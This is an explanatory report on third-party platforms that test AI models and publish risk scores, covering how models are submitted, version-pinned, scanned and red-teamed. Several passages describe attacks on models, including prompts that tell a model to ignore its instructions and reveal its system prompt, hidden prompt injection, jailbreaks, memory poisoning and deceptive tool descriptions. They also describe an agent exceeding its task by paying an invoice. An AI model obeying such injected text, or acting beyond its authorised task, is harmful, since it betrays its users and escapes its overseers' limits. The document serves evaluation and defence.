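# Public platforms that accept AI models for testing and publish risk scores

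## What model risk platforms are and who runs them

A model risk platform is a third-party service that tests AI models by a common method and publishes a risk profile of each one. The profile usually contains a score from 0 to 100 or a letter grade, broken down by type of risk. The operator is the organisation that runs the platform and decides what it publishes. Four platforms opened between 2023 and 2025: the AI Risk Database, the AI Secure LLM Safety Leaderboard, Libra-Leaderboard and RiskRubric. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most operators are companies, university groups or industry associations. The platforms' readers are mainly engineers who want to build on someone else's model and the security staff who have to approve it.

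### From submission to grade

RiskRubric, led by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, illustrates how the process works. Suppose a small company has trained a language model and put it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) reported more than 500,000 models on the site. The company mainly uploads the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, inspect it or alter it. Many commercial developers keep their weights private and offer only an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send text to the model and receive an answer. RiskRubric grades both types of model.

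The company, or anyone else who wants the model graded, makes a submission, asking the operator to test it. An evaluation engine, which CSA calls a scanner, then runs over 1,000 reliability tests to check whether the model answers consistently and handles odd input. It also sends the model over 200 adversarial prompts, inputs written to make a model break its rules or fail. For example, a prompt might tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions and print the confidential text its developer gave it. This is red-teaming, the security term for deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. The scanner also checks the code that comes with the model and reviews what the developer has published about the training data.

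A judge decides whether each response to an adversarial prompt counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a language model. If the judge finds that 30 of 200 attempts succeeded, the attack success rate is 15%. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes how the scanner logs the transcripts in which a model ignored its restrictions or disclosed hidden instructions, so that a security team can read them.

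RiskRubric uses the results to score the model on six pillars, or broad areas of risk: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. It uses a formula to combine these scores into a composite from 0 to 100, then converts the composite to a grade from A to F. It publishes the grade with the weaknesses found and suggested remedies, and lists the model on a leaderboard, a public table for comparing models by score. In September 2025, composite scores ranged from 47 to 94, with a median of 81, according to a Hugging Face post. A model scoring 75 would have been below the median but met the minimum that the post gave as an example for teams choosing a model.

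A buyer wants such a grade to provide assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. The letter B alone doesn't state a claim that anyone could check, so it needs to be tied to one, such as "This model rarely reveals its hidden instructions under these 200 attacks." How well the grade supports that claim depends on which version of the model the operator tested, which attacks it chose and how the judge assessed the responses.

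Some public trackers choose which models to test instead of taking submissions. The research organisation FAR.AI, for example, chose four leading models and ranked them by what it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Some indexes grade the companies that build AI rather than the models.

### The AI Risk Database

The oldest of the four platforms, the AI Risk Database, began with a narrower concern, that companies were downloading free models nobody independent had checked. Developers tended to choose a model by its reputation or by its model card, where the author reports the model's performance. Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, opened the database on 29 March 2023 as a free outside check. The company's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023) announced test results and risk scores for over 170,000 open models, gathered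 from Hugging Face and from PyTorch Hub, a similar collection.

The scores covered security, ethical and operational risk. To measure security risk, the company's software altered inputs as an attacker would, for instance by making small changes to an image or replacing letters with lookalikes. For ethical risk, it compared a model's performance across demographic groups. Operational risk concerned everyday disturbances, such as a typing error or a photograph flipped left to right. A model's score reflected how its pass rate compared with those of the other models tested.

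The first results were poor. Half of the image classifiers failed at least 38% of the tests with simple changes to the picture, and half failed at least 40% of the adversarial attacks. Half of the text models failed at least 14% of the adversarial changes. Some popular models also did poorly, with three image classifiers that had over 250,000 downloads ranking in the 36th percentile or lower for overall risk score.

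Robust Intelligence may have tested the behaviour of considerably fewer than 170,000 models. It ran these tests only when a model's public page named a dataset that the company could find, because the test data has to suit the model's task. Photographs of cars, for example, are little use for testing a classifier of skin lesions. The company did not say how many models met this condition.

File scans did not require finding a dataset. Several common model file formats, including Python's pickle format, can carry commands that a computer executes when it opens the file, so a file can do harm before anyone runs the model. The scanner looked for such commands and for components with known vulnerabilities, and it found one or the other in dozens of repositories. All the suspicious commands found by the time of the launch appeared to be benign or to serve demonstration and research, and some were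 Robust Intelligence's own. The database also listed the files in each version of a model (a "software bill of materials"), which let users trace one file through several models.

The database's vulnerability reports were the main reason it could be called a community resource. Anyone with an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could log in, describe a fault in a particular model and add links as evidence. Other users could then vote on the report's quality and accuracy. The company seeded the collection with reports generated by its own software. Voting is an easy way to filter reports in a database of this size, but votes record readers' opinions and do not show that anyone has reproduced the fault. The company hoped contributors would include the details needed to reproduce it, and described this as the ideal case.

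Robust Intelligence (2023) reported that the database held over 260,000 models by 9 August 2023, when it announced a partnership with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The partners released an enhanced, open-source version of the database on GitHub. Researchers at Indiana University were adding a way to scan the code repositories that developers had used to build the models, so that users could spot publicly reported flaws further up the supply chain.

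MITRE (2023) announced a "long-term plan" to host the database among the tools of ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, though some accounts of the partnership go further and say the database was moving to MITRE. The code did move. MITRE ATLAS's *AI Risk Database*, the project's GitHub page, holds the source code for the website, the server and the scanners, with directions for running a private copy. As of January 2025, the page still sent people with a vulnerability to report to the database's own website. It is uncertain whether that website is still in service at the end of 2026, and anyone who finds an old score there or quoted elsewhere should check its date. Running a private copy would not by itself provide current scores, because a database's scores date from its last round of scans.

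### Three platforms for language models

The later platforms focus on language models, where much of the risk lies in what the model writes. The AI Secure LLM Safety Leaderboard opened on 26 January 2024. The Secure Learning Lab, a university research group, built it on DecodingTrust, a set of tests it had introduced the year before with researchers from several universities, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety. Hugging Face's *An Introduction to AI Secure LLM Safety Leaderboard* (2024) listed eight "perspectives", equivalent to pillars: toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three forms of robustness to unusual or misleading input. In the toxicity tests, the lab combined difficult user prompts with 33 background instructions designed to mislead the model, and an automatic service rated the responses. The leaderboard had a public submission panel. According to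 *Hugging Face introduces leaderboards to evaluate model performance and trustworthiness*, anyone could submit an open model, while Hugging Face generally selected the closed ones. In October 2025, the lab's Hugging Face page, AI-Secure, still showed the leaderboard as running, but the date beside it was 22 November 2024.

Libra-Leaderboard followed in December 2024. Its operator, LibrAI, is a start-up founded in 2023 with support from the business incubator of MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. The first release covered 26 models from 14 organisations and used 57 safety datasets. Language models such as GPT-4 and Claude judged the replies in many of the tests. To reward developers for improving safety and capability together, the platform publishes a score for each and an overall score that favours models that do well on both (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Libra-Leaderboard*). It also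 has a public "arena", where visitors type a risky request, can disguise it with one of 12 ready-made attack methods, and compare the replies of two unnamed models.

RiskRubric came next. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, presented it on 4 August 2025 with grades for over 40 models, and it became generally available on 18 September with over 150. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) leads the project. Noma Security, which sells AI security software, built the assessment engine, and two other security firms, Haize Labs and Harmonic Security, contributed methods. The "first-ever" claim in CSA and Noma Security's *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (2025) is hard to defend, because the AI Risk Database had published risk scores two and a half years earlier and the AI Secure leaderboard had ranked language models since January 2024. RiskRubric's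 own descriptions also differ on how often it updates its grades. Sima said monthly, whereas CSA's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) said each model was scored daily. The difference matters to readers who want to know whether a grade reflects last week's update of a model.

CSA announced a second version on 8 June 2026. The first version relied on one scanner, which Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, called a single viewpoint and a single point of failure. In version 2, several organisations run their own scanners using a common method, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, and a confidence index shows how many different scanners contributed to a score. An "excessive agency" pillar, which concerns whether a system stays within its assigned bounds, replaces the reputation pillar. Version 2 also covers MCP servers, which give models access to outside tools and data through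 a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Catteddu also listed AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with such tools, but the press release of the same day mentioned only the servers.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) promised RiskRubric version 2 for the third quarter of 2026 in its release *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026). As of early December there is no sign of a launch notice, although the platform may have opened without one. SecurityBrief US reported in June that Tumeryk had joined the scheme, but a partner can be ready to produce scores before the public platform opens. Until CSA confirms a launch, it is safer to treat version 2 as planned and to assume that any existing RiskRubric grade comes from version 1.

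### What "community" means on these platforms

Operators often use the word "community" to describe their platforms. Robust Intelligence called its database "community-supported", and Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025) called RiskRubric a free community tool while naming the four organisations that had built it. The word can mean that anyone may submit a model for testing, that outsiders contribute tests or report faults, or that outsiders have a binding say in the method and in what the operator publishes. A platform can be open in one of these ways without being open in the others.

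| Platform | Operator | Anyone may submit a model | Outsiders contribute tests or reports | Outsiders govern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Database | Robust Intelligence, later with MITRE | Not needed: the operator collected public models itself | Yes: fault reports, with votes on them | No |
| AI Secure LLM Safety Leaderboard | Secure Learning Lab | Yes, for open models | No public route described | No |
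| Libra-Leaderboard | LibrAI | No public route described | In part: visitors rate answers in the arena | No |
| RiskRubric, version 1 | CSA with partner companies | Yes, by submission or suggestion | Partner companies do; the public gives feedback | No: CSA stated an intention |
| RiskRubric, version 2 (announced) | CSA | Not yet clear | Yes, for organisations whose scanners qualify | No: CSA governs the method |

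Li and colleagues intended visitors' ratings to count towards a model's score on Libra-Leaderboard, but left them out of the first release because the arena that collects them was too new to have enough data. Two months later, in MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025), Li described the ratings as already reflected in the leaderboard. Outsiders can also run the tests themselves by following the instructions on the platform's code page, LibrAI's *LibrA-Eval*, but every run requires an access key from LibrAI because the company hosts most of the judges. These runs give a developer a rough idea of how a model would score, but the results do not enter the public table.

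The last column has the fewest entries, and it bears most directly on trust. Open submission widens the range of models on a platform, and outside reports can reveal faults that the standard tests miss, but neither gives anyone the power to change a bad test or make the operator correct a grade. RiskRubric has come closest to offering that power. Reavis, CSA's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that CSA intended its working groups to govern the scoring rubric, and in the meantime invited people to share ideas and ask questions in a public Slack channel. Nine months later, Catteddu wrote that CSA would govern the methodology, without mentioning the working groups. The two statements are compatible if CSA plans to act through those groups, but it has not said who would sit on them or whether it would have to follow their decisions.

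## Submitting a model and fixing what exactly is tested

The model name on a submission can refer to several versions of the weights, compressed copies, and services that run the model with different settings. Some of these behave differently enough to change a safety score. An operator has to decide what to accept, check that the files are safe to open, and specify which version and settings the score applies to before publishing anything.

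### Ways to submit a model

The AI Secure leaderboard had unusually explicit rules. In its launch post, Hugging Face told developers to make the model public, convert its weights to the safetensors file format, and check that it loaded with AutoClasses, the standard loading functions in Hugging Face's software library. The leaderboard did not yet support models that needed custom code to load. The post gave reasons for only some of these conditions, but all of them protect the operator.

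With public weights, the operator has nothing to keep confidential, and other people can repeat the test on the same files. The safetensors format holds only the weights and a short description of them, so unlike a pickle file, it can't carry commands. The AutoClasses requirement lets one script handle every submission, because these functions read the model's configuration file and pick the right code to run it. If loading fails, according to the post, the developer has probably uploaded the model incorrectly. A model with custom code is the biggest danger, because the operator's machine would run a stranger's program and expose any passwords and data stored there. Hugging Face described the exclusion of such models as a temporary gap that the team was working on. Together the rules exclude models whose designs are too new for the standard library and all models with private weights.

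An operator can test a private model only through an API. *Run Leaderboard*, the technical documentation for the safety leaderboard of the security company Enkrypt AI, lists the service's address, an access key and the model's name as requirements for such a test. The provider's name and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text, are optional. Only people with accounts at Enkrypt AI or the software company Anaconda can start a leaderboard run. Anyone else who wants a model on the public leaderboard has to write to Anaconda. The prompts, attack methods and judge are fixed, and the system rejects any request to change them, so that scores remain comparable.

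Enkrypt AI's form has no field for the version of the weights. It also allows a test to pass through a relay inside the customer's own network, in which case the name on the run can differ from the name the customer's system uses for the model. Limiting runs to staff therefore helps only if the staff check which model is actually being tested.

RiskRubric takes submissions and suggestions, but Harmonic Security also advertised "No vendor submission required", meaning the operator can grade a public model without being asked. This stops developers from avoiding a grade for a weak model by not submitting it. But when a model is graded this way, its developer has not confirmed that the operator tested the right version with sensible settings.

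Two smaller projects accept submissions through GitHub. Beaver Framework, which calculates guaranteed limits on how likely a model is to break a given rule, asks developers to open a pull request. This is a proposed change to a project's files that the owners can review before accepting, and it leaves a public history of who asked for what. R-Judge's *Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how well they recognise risks in the behaviour of AI agents, invites people to run the test themselves and send in their scores by email or through GitHub. This requires almost nothing from the operator, but the operator can't tell from a score alone which model produced the answers, or whether the submitter ran the test several times and sent the best result.

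RiskRubric version 2 may also accept MCP servers. PointGuard AI, one of its partners, intends to let people submit new ones for testing on demand. An MCP server has no weights of its own, so its record would need to include its code version and a list of the tools it offers.

Open submission is common among AI leaderboards in general, but far from universal. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) listed 24 leaderboard entries for text, image, speech and video models and found 13 open to submission. Most of these compare general ability rather than risk. The list also repeats some platforms. Artificial Analysis, which takes no submissions, appears five times, and Chat Arena, which accepts them, appears twice. If each platform is counted once, 12 of 19 are open.

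### Scanning the files

The operator should scan a model's files before opening them to test its behaviour. In the AI Risk Database, Robust Intelligence put file scans in one part of a model's entry and risk scores from behaviour tests in another. Its scanner covered five kinds of file, including pickle, PyTorch and YAML. It looked for commands such as `os.system`, which passes an instruction to the operating system, and `eval`, which runs text as code.

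The scanner found `eval` 54 times in YAML files alone, where it was apparently used for harmless arithmetic, so somebody should read each matched command and work out what it does. The absence of a match is only weak evidence that a file is safe, because an attacker can disguise a command or use one that the scanner doesn't look for. Using a format that can't carry commands, such as safetensors, is therefore better protection than scanning a format that can.

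Scanning a model's files can't replace testing its behaviour, or vice versa. A model might sort film reviews perfectly while its file contains code that steals passwords, and a harmless safetensors file might hold a model that helps with any crime the user describes. A file scan also can't detect bad behaviour that someone has trained into the weights and tied to a secret trigger. If the operator reaches the model only through an API, it has no files to scan, and any malicious code in them would run on someone else's machine.

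### Naming one version

The scan and the behaviour tests should cover the same files, which requires a way to name them exactly. The AI Risk Database used package URLs, a common naming scheme for software. Robust Intelligence gave this example:

`pkg:huggingface/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english@da4550f926c3cc88b2a4617ce78db8145801a8f5`

The first part, `pkg`, marks the text as a package identifier, and `huggingface` is the site that holds the model. The long name in the middle names the repository, the folder where the developer keeps the model's files. Here it also describes the model, a small English language model called DistilBERT that ignores capital letters and was fine-tuned (trained further) on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

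The 40 characters after the @ sign are the commit hash. A commit is a saved state of every file in the repository, and the version-control software calculates the hash from the contents of those files and their history. If the developer replaces the weights or edits the configuration, the name stays the same but the new commit gets a different hash. Without the hash, the identifier refers to whatever files are in the repository when someone looks it up.

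Closed models have no public hash. The nearest substitute is a dated version name such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, which identifies a fixed model only if the developer keeps its promise not to change that version. An undated name may refer to a new model next month. The operator should also date its tests, because platforms such as RiskRubric repeat them.

Even with a full commit hash, the same files can produce different answers depending on how the operator runs them. The operator can load the weights at lower numerical precision, using fewer bits for each one, to save memory, and can include or omit a system prompt. It also chooses the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each next word. The best known is temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, while higher values make the choice more random.

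The inference engine, the software that runs the model, is easier to forget. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five popular engines with Hugging Face's own on tests of mathematics, science, factual knowledge and coding. Such research has shown that the engine can change a model's outputs even when the weights and sampling settings are the same. Some models also have more than one mode. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because users can switch its step-by-step "thinking" on or off without changing the weights. The paper treats switching modes as a change that can itself affect safety, so a score for one mode should not be assumed to hold for the other.

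### Fine-tuned copies

Many people use a copy of a model that somebody else has altered. Suri and colleagues counted 220.4 million downloads of text-generation models from Hugging Face in one month of 2025, of which 82.8 million, or about 38%, were derivative models. Fine-tuned models made up 22% of all downloads, and quantised models, which are compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, made up another 15%. If a platform tests only the originals, its grades apply to these derivatives only to the extent that the alterations leave the models' safety unchanged.

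Fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training material is harmless. *SafeTune* (2026), a paper about software for finding and repairing such damage, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model refused 87.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, before fine-tuning and 57.5% afterwards. Its score on a test of medical knowledge fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who checked only the medical answers would have missed the drop in refusals.

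Medical models already in circulation differ even more. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical queries and used GPT-5 to judge the responses. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an unsafe response to 1.6% of the queries. Three medical models from the same Llama 3.1 family gave unsafe responses to 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%. Fine-tuning may not have caused the whole gap, because some developers start from a version of the model that has not had safety training. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the original model's grade could underestimate the risk of using one of the medical models.

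Some derivatives are safer than the model they came from. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the model itself. Their safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average, or about 3.1 points lower without the version Meta released before instruction training. Of the seven remaining models, one scored 14.2 points worse than the original and another 6.2 points better. On tests of whether a model would help with cyberattacks, the range was wider, from 29.9 points worse to 16.2 points better. The researchers favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these figures show how much derivatives can vary but not how a typical one scores.

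Fine-tuning also changed safety in both directions in a controlled experiment. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, using four training set-ups for each combination. They asked the fine-tuned models 1,840 safety questions after each of five passes through the training data. Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average than at the start, and one of the others was safer.

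Part of the change in that experiment had little to do with safety. Models trained to answer science questions with a single letter answered the safety questions in much the same way, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. An operator should therefore read some of a derivative's responses before publishing a surprising score.

### Compressed copies

Compressing a model can change how it responds to jailbreak prompts, even though compression doesn't teach it anything new. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave the same prompts to three small 16-bit chat models and to compressed copies of them. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's refusals. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them, and a 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. An 8-bit copy showed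 no clear difference from the original.

The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at spotting harm. Another of the three models, Qwen2.5-3B, changed in the opposite direction under a different test. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the automatic judge found that the original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%. A 4-bit copy made with a different program, llama.cpp, showed neither change. Recording only "4-bit" is therefore too vague. The operator needs to name the program and settings that made the copy or, better, give the hash of the compressed files.

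In other experiments, too, the effect depended on the model and the method. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B with 300 prompts per test. After one form of 4-bit compression, the model went along with requests to deceive 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%. On SORRY-Bench, a test of unsafe requests, its compliance rate rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but this difference of only 13 prompts could be chance. A copy compressed by another method, AWQ, complied less often than the original on the same test, at 11.0%.

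Averages can hide these changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often a group of small models refused 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The average refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one model's rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) looked for a compression format that could be approved without testing safety directly and found none. Q4_K_M, the llama.cpp format that had made no difference in Kaya's experiment, failed in one case out of six. The paper also warns against approving a compressed copy just because its general quality has held up. A platform can reasonably list a derivative beside its parent, but it should mark the derivative as untested until it has its own score.

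### Models on other people's servers

An open model can also change between its repository and the user, because many people use it through a hosting company. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 37 endpoints, or service addresses, that offered one of two open models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Eight used 4-bit weights and ten did not state their precision. Two hosts documented that they add their own system prompt. The temperature setting had no effect at six endpoints, so an operator that requested a temperature of zero would have recorded a setting that the host never applied. The hosts are not necessarily being dishonest, but a score from one endpoint may not hold for another.

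Some resellers appear to provide a different model altogether. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. The researchers tested three of them, with eight models on each, by sending identifying questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%), the replies matched a model other than the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

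When Zhang and colleagues tried this technique, called fingerprinting, on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Those rates are too low to explain 11 failures out of 24, although the trial covered only a few kinds of substitution.

Safety results differed too. The researchers gave Gemini-2.5-flash 100 harmful requests disguised with FlipAttack, which reverses the letters. Google's official API scored 0.90 for harmfulness (higher is worse), while all three resellers scored about 0.67. A platform testing through a reseller would have made the model look safer than it was. The fingerprints at all three resellers had matched Gemini-2.5-flash, so even a service that passes an identity check can give a misleading score.

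Smaller changes are harder to detect from the outside. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of original models from that of their compressed copies. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When asked about themselves, models could often name their developer, but they gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make them misidentify themselves.

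Newer methods are better at detecting outright substitution. One, developed by Mei and colleagues, measures how surprising each reply would be if the named model had written it. With 200 requests, which cost under 16 US cents, it could usually detect a host that was answering one request in ten with a different model. But the auditor needs the named model's weights, and the method did not flag the 4-bit endpoints when replies were short. It is safest for operators to run open models on their own machines and test closed ones through the developer's official API.

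### A submission record

All these details belong in a record that the operator publishes with the score. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a good example, SimpleAudit, an auditing tool that saves a structured file for every run. The file identifies the tested model and the judge, and includes the provider's settings, the sampling settings, the version of the test scenarios, the full transcript and the score. Other people can use these files to recalculate the paper's results.

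The example below is for an invented company that fine-tuned a small open model to answer patients' questions about appointments. For a closed model, the operator would replace the commit hash with the developer's dated version name and give the official API as the host. It would also note any setting it requested but could not confirm. The system prompt entry matters especially to buyers, because a product built on the model will probably have its own system prompt and may behave differently than the model did in testing.

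| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Submitted by | Northfield Clinics, the developer, on 3 November 2026 |
| Model and version | `pkg:huggingface/northfield/front-desk-3b@3f9c1e7ab2d40586c1f7e93a5d28b4706ec9a1f3` |
| Parent model | `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/chat-3b@81b5d20c7fe3496aa0d8c25e174fb9635d0ae2c8` |
| Alteration | Fine-tuned on 12,000 conversations about appointments; not compressed |
| Files | Safetensors; no custom code needed |
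| File scan | No suspicious commands found on 4 November 2026, scanner version 2.3 |
| Precision during the test | 16-bit (bf16), as uploaded |
| Host | The operator's own server |
| Inference engine | vLLM 0.19.1, default settings |
| System prompt | None |
| Thinking mode | The model has none |
| Sampling | Temperature 0; one reply per prompt; at most 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per reply |
| Tests and judge | Test set 1.4; judge version 2.0 |
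| Dates of the test | 5 and 6 November 2026 |
| Score covers | This commit at 16-bit precision; compressed copies and later commits need their own tests |

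## Choosing which risks to test

Once an operator knows exactly which model it has, it must decide what to test for. It can start from an existing list of risks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) applies frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security flaws. But a risk such as leaking personal data is too broad to test directly. The operator has to turn it into specific prompts and a rule for what counts as a failure, and each step leaves out part of the original risk.

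### From a worry to a test

A model might repeat an email address that it memorised in training, or reveal something a user told it earlier in the conversation. It might also persuade users to give away details they should keep private. According to Sima, RiskRubric's first version checks whether a model will ask for personal data and probes for leaks from its training data. The AI Secure leaderboard tests for leaks from training data and from conversations, and for how well a model understands privacy-related words. Both platforms publish a privacy score, but asking users for their phone numbers would lower a model's score only on RiskRubric.

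The operator then needs a rule for what counts as a leak. RiskRubric divides each pillar into indicators, which are narrower things to measure. The relevant indicator is P1, "Leakage of Personal Information". Reavis described it as covering any sensitive personal data in a model's output, and the scanner tags each case by severity. A rule like this can miss context, such as the difference between a hospital's switchboard number, which is harmless, and a patient's mobile number. Models also invent plausible card numbers, which look like leaks but expose nobody's data. The operator would often need to search the training data to tell an invented number from a memorised one, and few developers of closed models allow that.

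The platform then chooses its prompts, and small differences in wording can change the result. In early 2024, Hugging Face reported that GPT-4 might keep a piece of information private when told it "in confidence" but leak it when told "confidentially". A test that used only the first phrase would have made GPT-4 look safer than it was.

Software can now do much of this work. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) introduced Aymara AI, a platform that turns a written safety policy into adversarial prompts and rates the responses with an AI judge that its makers had checked against human ratings. Across ten areas of risk, the 20 models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but did badly in areas that were more complex or less clearly specified, notably privacy. They may be worse at protecting privacy, but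 the model and the judge can also disagree about what breaks a vague policy. When nearly every model fails a test, the operator should check its own policy for vagueness before concluding that the models are unsafe.

Finally, the scanner reduces the responses to a rate. Readers can't tell from the rate alone whether a model disclosed a celebrity's birthday or a stranger's card number, so the severity tags and transcripts are worth publishing.

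### RiskRubric's six original pillars

In RiskRubric's first version, four pillars depend on how the model behaves when tested, one on documents and one on track record.

| Pillar | What version 1 checks | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published data sources, disclosures about training, licence terms | Documents |
| Reliability | How much the model's output varies when the scanner repeats a test | Behaviour under test |
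| Security | Resistance to prompt injection, jailbreaks and attempts to make it run hostile code | Behaviour under test |
| Privacy | Willingness to ask for personal data; leaks from training data | Behaviour under test |
| Safety | Whether adversarial prompts get past the filters on harmful content; factual errors | Behaviour under test |
| Reputation | The model's history and its improvement over time | Track record |

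Prompt injection, in the security row, means giving a model text that overrides the instructions it is supposed to follow. An attacker can type the text directly or hide it in a web page or document that the model will read.

The transparency score measures how much a developer discloses, which is weak evidence of how its model will behave. A developer could document its training data thoroughly and still release a model that helps with fraud. Transparency does matter to a buyer who needs to know whether the licence permits commercial use.

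The reliability pillar also covers less than its name suggests. A model that recommends the same wrong dose of a medicine every time has no variance. RiskRubric checks for factual errors under safety, where its "Misinformation Generation" indicator compares the model's answers with trusted references. A buyer who wants accurate answers has to look at the safety pillar, and could easily be misled by a high reliability score.

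Reputation always had the smallest weight in the composite score, and CSA plans to drop it. Catteddu explained that it "conflated vendor track record with model behavior". A careful company can release a bad model, and a good model can come from an unknown company with no history to examine. Without the reputation score, buyers will have to find out for themselves whether a developer fixes reported faults, because a test of one version can't show that.

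### Excessive agency, agents and tool servers

An agent would lose marks under Excessive Agency, the replacement pillar, for going beyond its task. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise unpaid invoices, and the agent also pays one. Even if the summary is accurate and polite, nobody authorised the payment. PointGuard AI, which will run one of the version 2 scanners, includes abuse of privileges in this pillar, along with "goal drift", in which a system gradually departs from its task.

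CSA added the pillar because companies increasingly connect models to tools and let them act. Catteddu argued that testing only the model misses much of what an attacker could target. Version 2 would therefore treat models, MCP servers and agents as separate types of service and adjust the scoring for each. Scanners would test how models respond to hostile and ordinary prompts, and how agents carry out whole tasks.

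MCP servers need their own tests, and PointGuard AI helped CSA write the indicators for them. One indicator, "tool description fidelity", matters because a model chooses a tool based on its description. If a server describes a tool as reading a calendar, and the tool also sends the entries to a stranger, the model cannot easily detect this. Another indicator covers passwords and access keys left in the server's code. Others cover who provides the server and whether its tools run reliably. A scanner can check some of these by inspecting code and records, without querying a model.

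Agents bring further risks, such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. The agent may act on it days later, in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious. A scanner that starts every test with an empty memory would miss this, so the operator has to plan tests that run over several sessions.

Excessive agency is harder to define for a model on its own. An action is excessive only if it goes beyond some limit, and a model without tools or a job has no obvious limits. A scanner would have to invent a task, provide some tools and set the permissions. Two scanners that set the permissions differently could reasonably give the same model different scores. An operator that publishes a score for this pillar should publish the permissions with it.

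### What other platforms cover

The platforms cover different risks. Stacklok, a software security company, runs an LLM Security Leaderboard that accepts submissions and focuses on secure programming. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks catastrophic risks in models from 15 leading developers. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025.

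| Platform | What it covers | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Secure | Eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics, fairness, robustness to adversarial input, robustness to unfamiliar input, robustness to misleading examples | Put a question in Shakespearean English and see whether the model still copes |
| Libra-Leaderboard | Four task types: openly risky requests, adversarial attacks, attacks that set instructions against each other, over-refusal | Make a harmless request that resembles a harmful one |
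| Stacklok | Four measures: safe file format, recognition of bad software packages, knowledge of published vulnerabilities, recognition of flaws in code | Ask the model to install a package known to be malicious |
| Concordia AI | Four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, loss of control | Measure what the model knows about biology and whether it refuses harmful questions |

Libra-Leaderboard's over-refusal tests serve as a check on the other three types, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusing dangerous ones but would be useless. Li and colleagues found that some models overreacted to harmless prompts. They also sorted the test questions into 11 kinds of harmful content, including less familiar ones like encouraging people to rely too much on a chatbot or to treat it as human.

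A platform can cover many risks and still include tests of limited use. In Libra-Leaderboard's first release, models averaged above 0.9 out of 1 on about a third of the tasks. Such tasks can identify an unusually bad model but do little to distinguish between good ones. Average scores also hid specific weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked first but did poorly on a task that tried to extract its hidden instructions. That result would have mattered more than the ranking to a company that wanted to keep its system prompt secret.

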